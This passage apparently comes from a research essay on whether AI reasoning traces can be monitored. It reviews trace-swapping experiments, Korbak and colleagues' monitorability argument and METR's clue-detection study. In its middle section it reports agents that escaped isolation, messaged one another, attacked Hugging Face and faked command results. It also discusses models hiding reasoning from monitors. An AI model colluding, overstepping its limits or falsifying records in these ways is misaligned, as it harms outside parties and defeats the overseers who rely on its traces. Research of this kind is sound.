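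The main experimental evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) comes from small models trained to solve mazes. Some learned from traces of a standard search algorithm, and others from traces swapped between mazes. The swapped traces worked as well as the correct ones or better. This shows that a model can learn from traces that make no sense for the problem at hand, but not that a trained model ignores what it writes. Testing that requires changing the trace of the same model, as Mouseli and Moayedi did in the file task. The maze result also did not carry over to the word problems, where swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces. The paper nevertheless concludes that relying on traces for safety monitoring is unwise until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to the model's computation.

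Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the written trace, so the trace's content must affect the outcome on tasks that need such a chain. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only through a token that the model writes. When a task doesn't require a trace, a model may still tend to write down what it is doing, but they consider this less dependable. They also accept that traces are incomplete and that harmful reasoning could stay in the activations while the text looks harmless.

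Korbak and colleagues' argument predicts that an agent probably needs to write out its reasoning to track a dozen changes of a hidden state. It can choose a move in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without writing anything, so its trace there may not affect the move. Even when an agent needs to write, the argument does not guarantee that people can understand the text. A model could in principle use words to mean something else entirely, and Korbak and colleagues rely on its training on human language to make this unlikely. They warn that several developments could make models less likely to use words in their ordinary sense, including much more training on outcomes alone, rewards for traces that look good, and new designs that let models reason at length in their activations.

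The two groups give developers opposite advice. Kambhampati and colleagues would let models write whatever improves their answers, readable or not, and establish trust by checking the answers. They point out that a DeepSeek model lost some accuracy when the company retrained it to stop mixing English and Chinese in its traces. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well people can monitor traces and to weigh any loss of monitorability when deciding how to train a model. They have the better case when the concern is an agent's intentions, which, unlike a poker move or a mathematical answer, usually can't be checked without reading the trace.

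METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests whether a reader can tell from a trace what the model did, which is a weaker question than whether the trace gives the real reasons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took maths questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 kinds of clue gave the answer outright, while one was an email exchange containing a riddle and a note that adding 4 to its solution gives the answer.

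In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing, METR found only three traces that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient, because a trace that worked through the clue's arithmetic but attributed the numbers to a dream would pass. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore, and the prompt may have made the models more likely to disclose using them.

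A second model then read the question, the trace and the answer, without seeing the clue, and judged whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that hadn't. It did almost as well with simple clues, which the traces often left out. How useful this is depends on how common clue use is. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the second model would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms, so about one alarm in five would be correct.

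A trace could be informative in this way without affecting the answer. If a model settles on the leaked answer first and then writes a few lines that never derive it, a reader can tell from the missing derivation that the model used the leak. METR's result therefore supports reading traces to find out what a model did, but it is not evidence that the text caused the model to do it.

### Who can read and replay the traces

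Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users their models' full traces. Someone who has only a summary cannot tell whether something missing from it was also missing from the full trace.

Even full reasoning traces are not enough to establish causation if nobody can rerun the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another during a hacking test, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, and they describe this work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

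The agents were often frank in their traces. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and it carried on. METR searched for agents that shaped their reasoning to fool the automatic scorer and found none, although many tried to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts contained faked command results, and the ones METR noticed were small tests.

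The investigators had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents stated for joining the attack. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, a search for solutions or other agents' records in 89, a wish for shared infrastructure or credentials in 66, and opportunistic exploration in 44. Another 25 cited an assignment, 25 hoped to reset their target program, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The agents averaged 3.7 reasons each, so the problem of redundant reasons arises here on a large scale, since any one reason might have been enough and the counts do not show which were. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on the labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

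Researchers could have tested the stated reasons by restarting an agent just before it joined and either removing the other agents' messages or giving it a task it could solve. But about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could run it. The report also paraphrases many traces because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts.

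The incident was close to an experiment because the agents did not choose their tasks, and the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by accident. Comparing how often agents with possible and impossible tasks began to cheat would give fairly good evidence about whether impossibility caused the cheating. METR says that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which fits the reason they gave.

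### From small models to stronger ones

Most experiments that change a model's trace or activations use open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the word-problem models are far smaller. The results could fail to transfer to stronger models, which may depend on their traces either less or more. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a stronger model may depend less on its trace for the same task, and Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require a trace as models improve. But people also give stronger models harder tasks, which may again require a trace.

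On harder tasks, a trace can become more important to the model but less reliable for the reader. In the word problems, traces mattered most on the long problems, where the model had little success without them. Those were also the problems on which correct answers most often came with invalid steps.

Comparing a small and a large model on the same game confounds ability with the need to write out reasoning. An experimenter could match the models by how well they play without a trace, much as METR graded its clues by how well each model could use them without writing. If an 8-billion-parameter model and a much larger one both play at chance without written reasoning, and swapping their traces reverses the moves of both, that is some evidence that the finding generalizes. If the small model needs its trace to track one hidden fact and the large one does not, the experimenter would need to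 give the large model a harder game.
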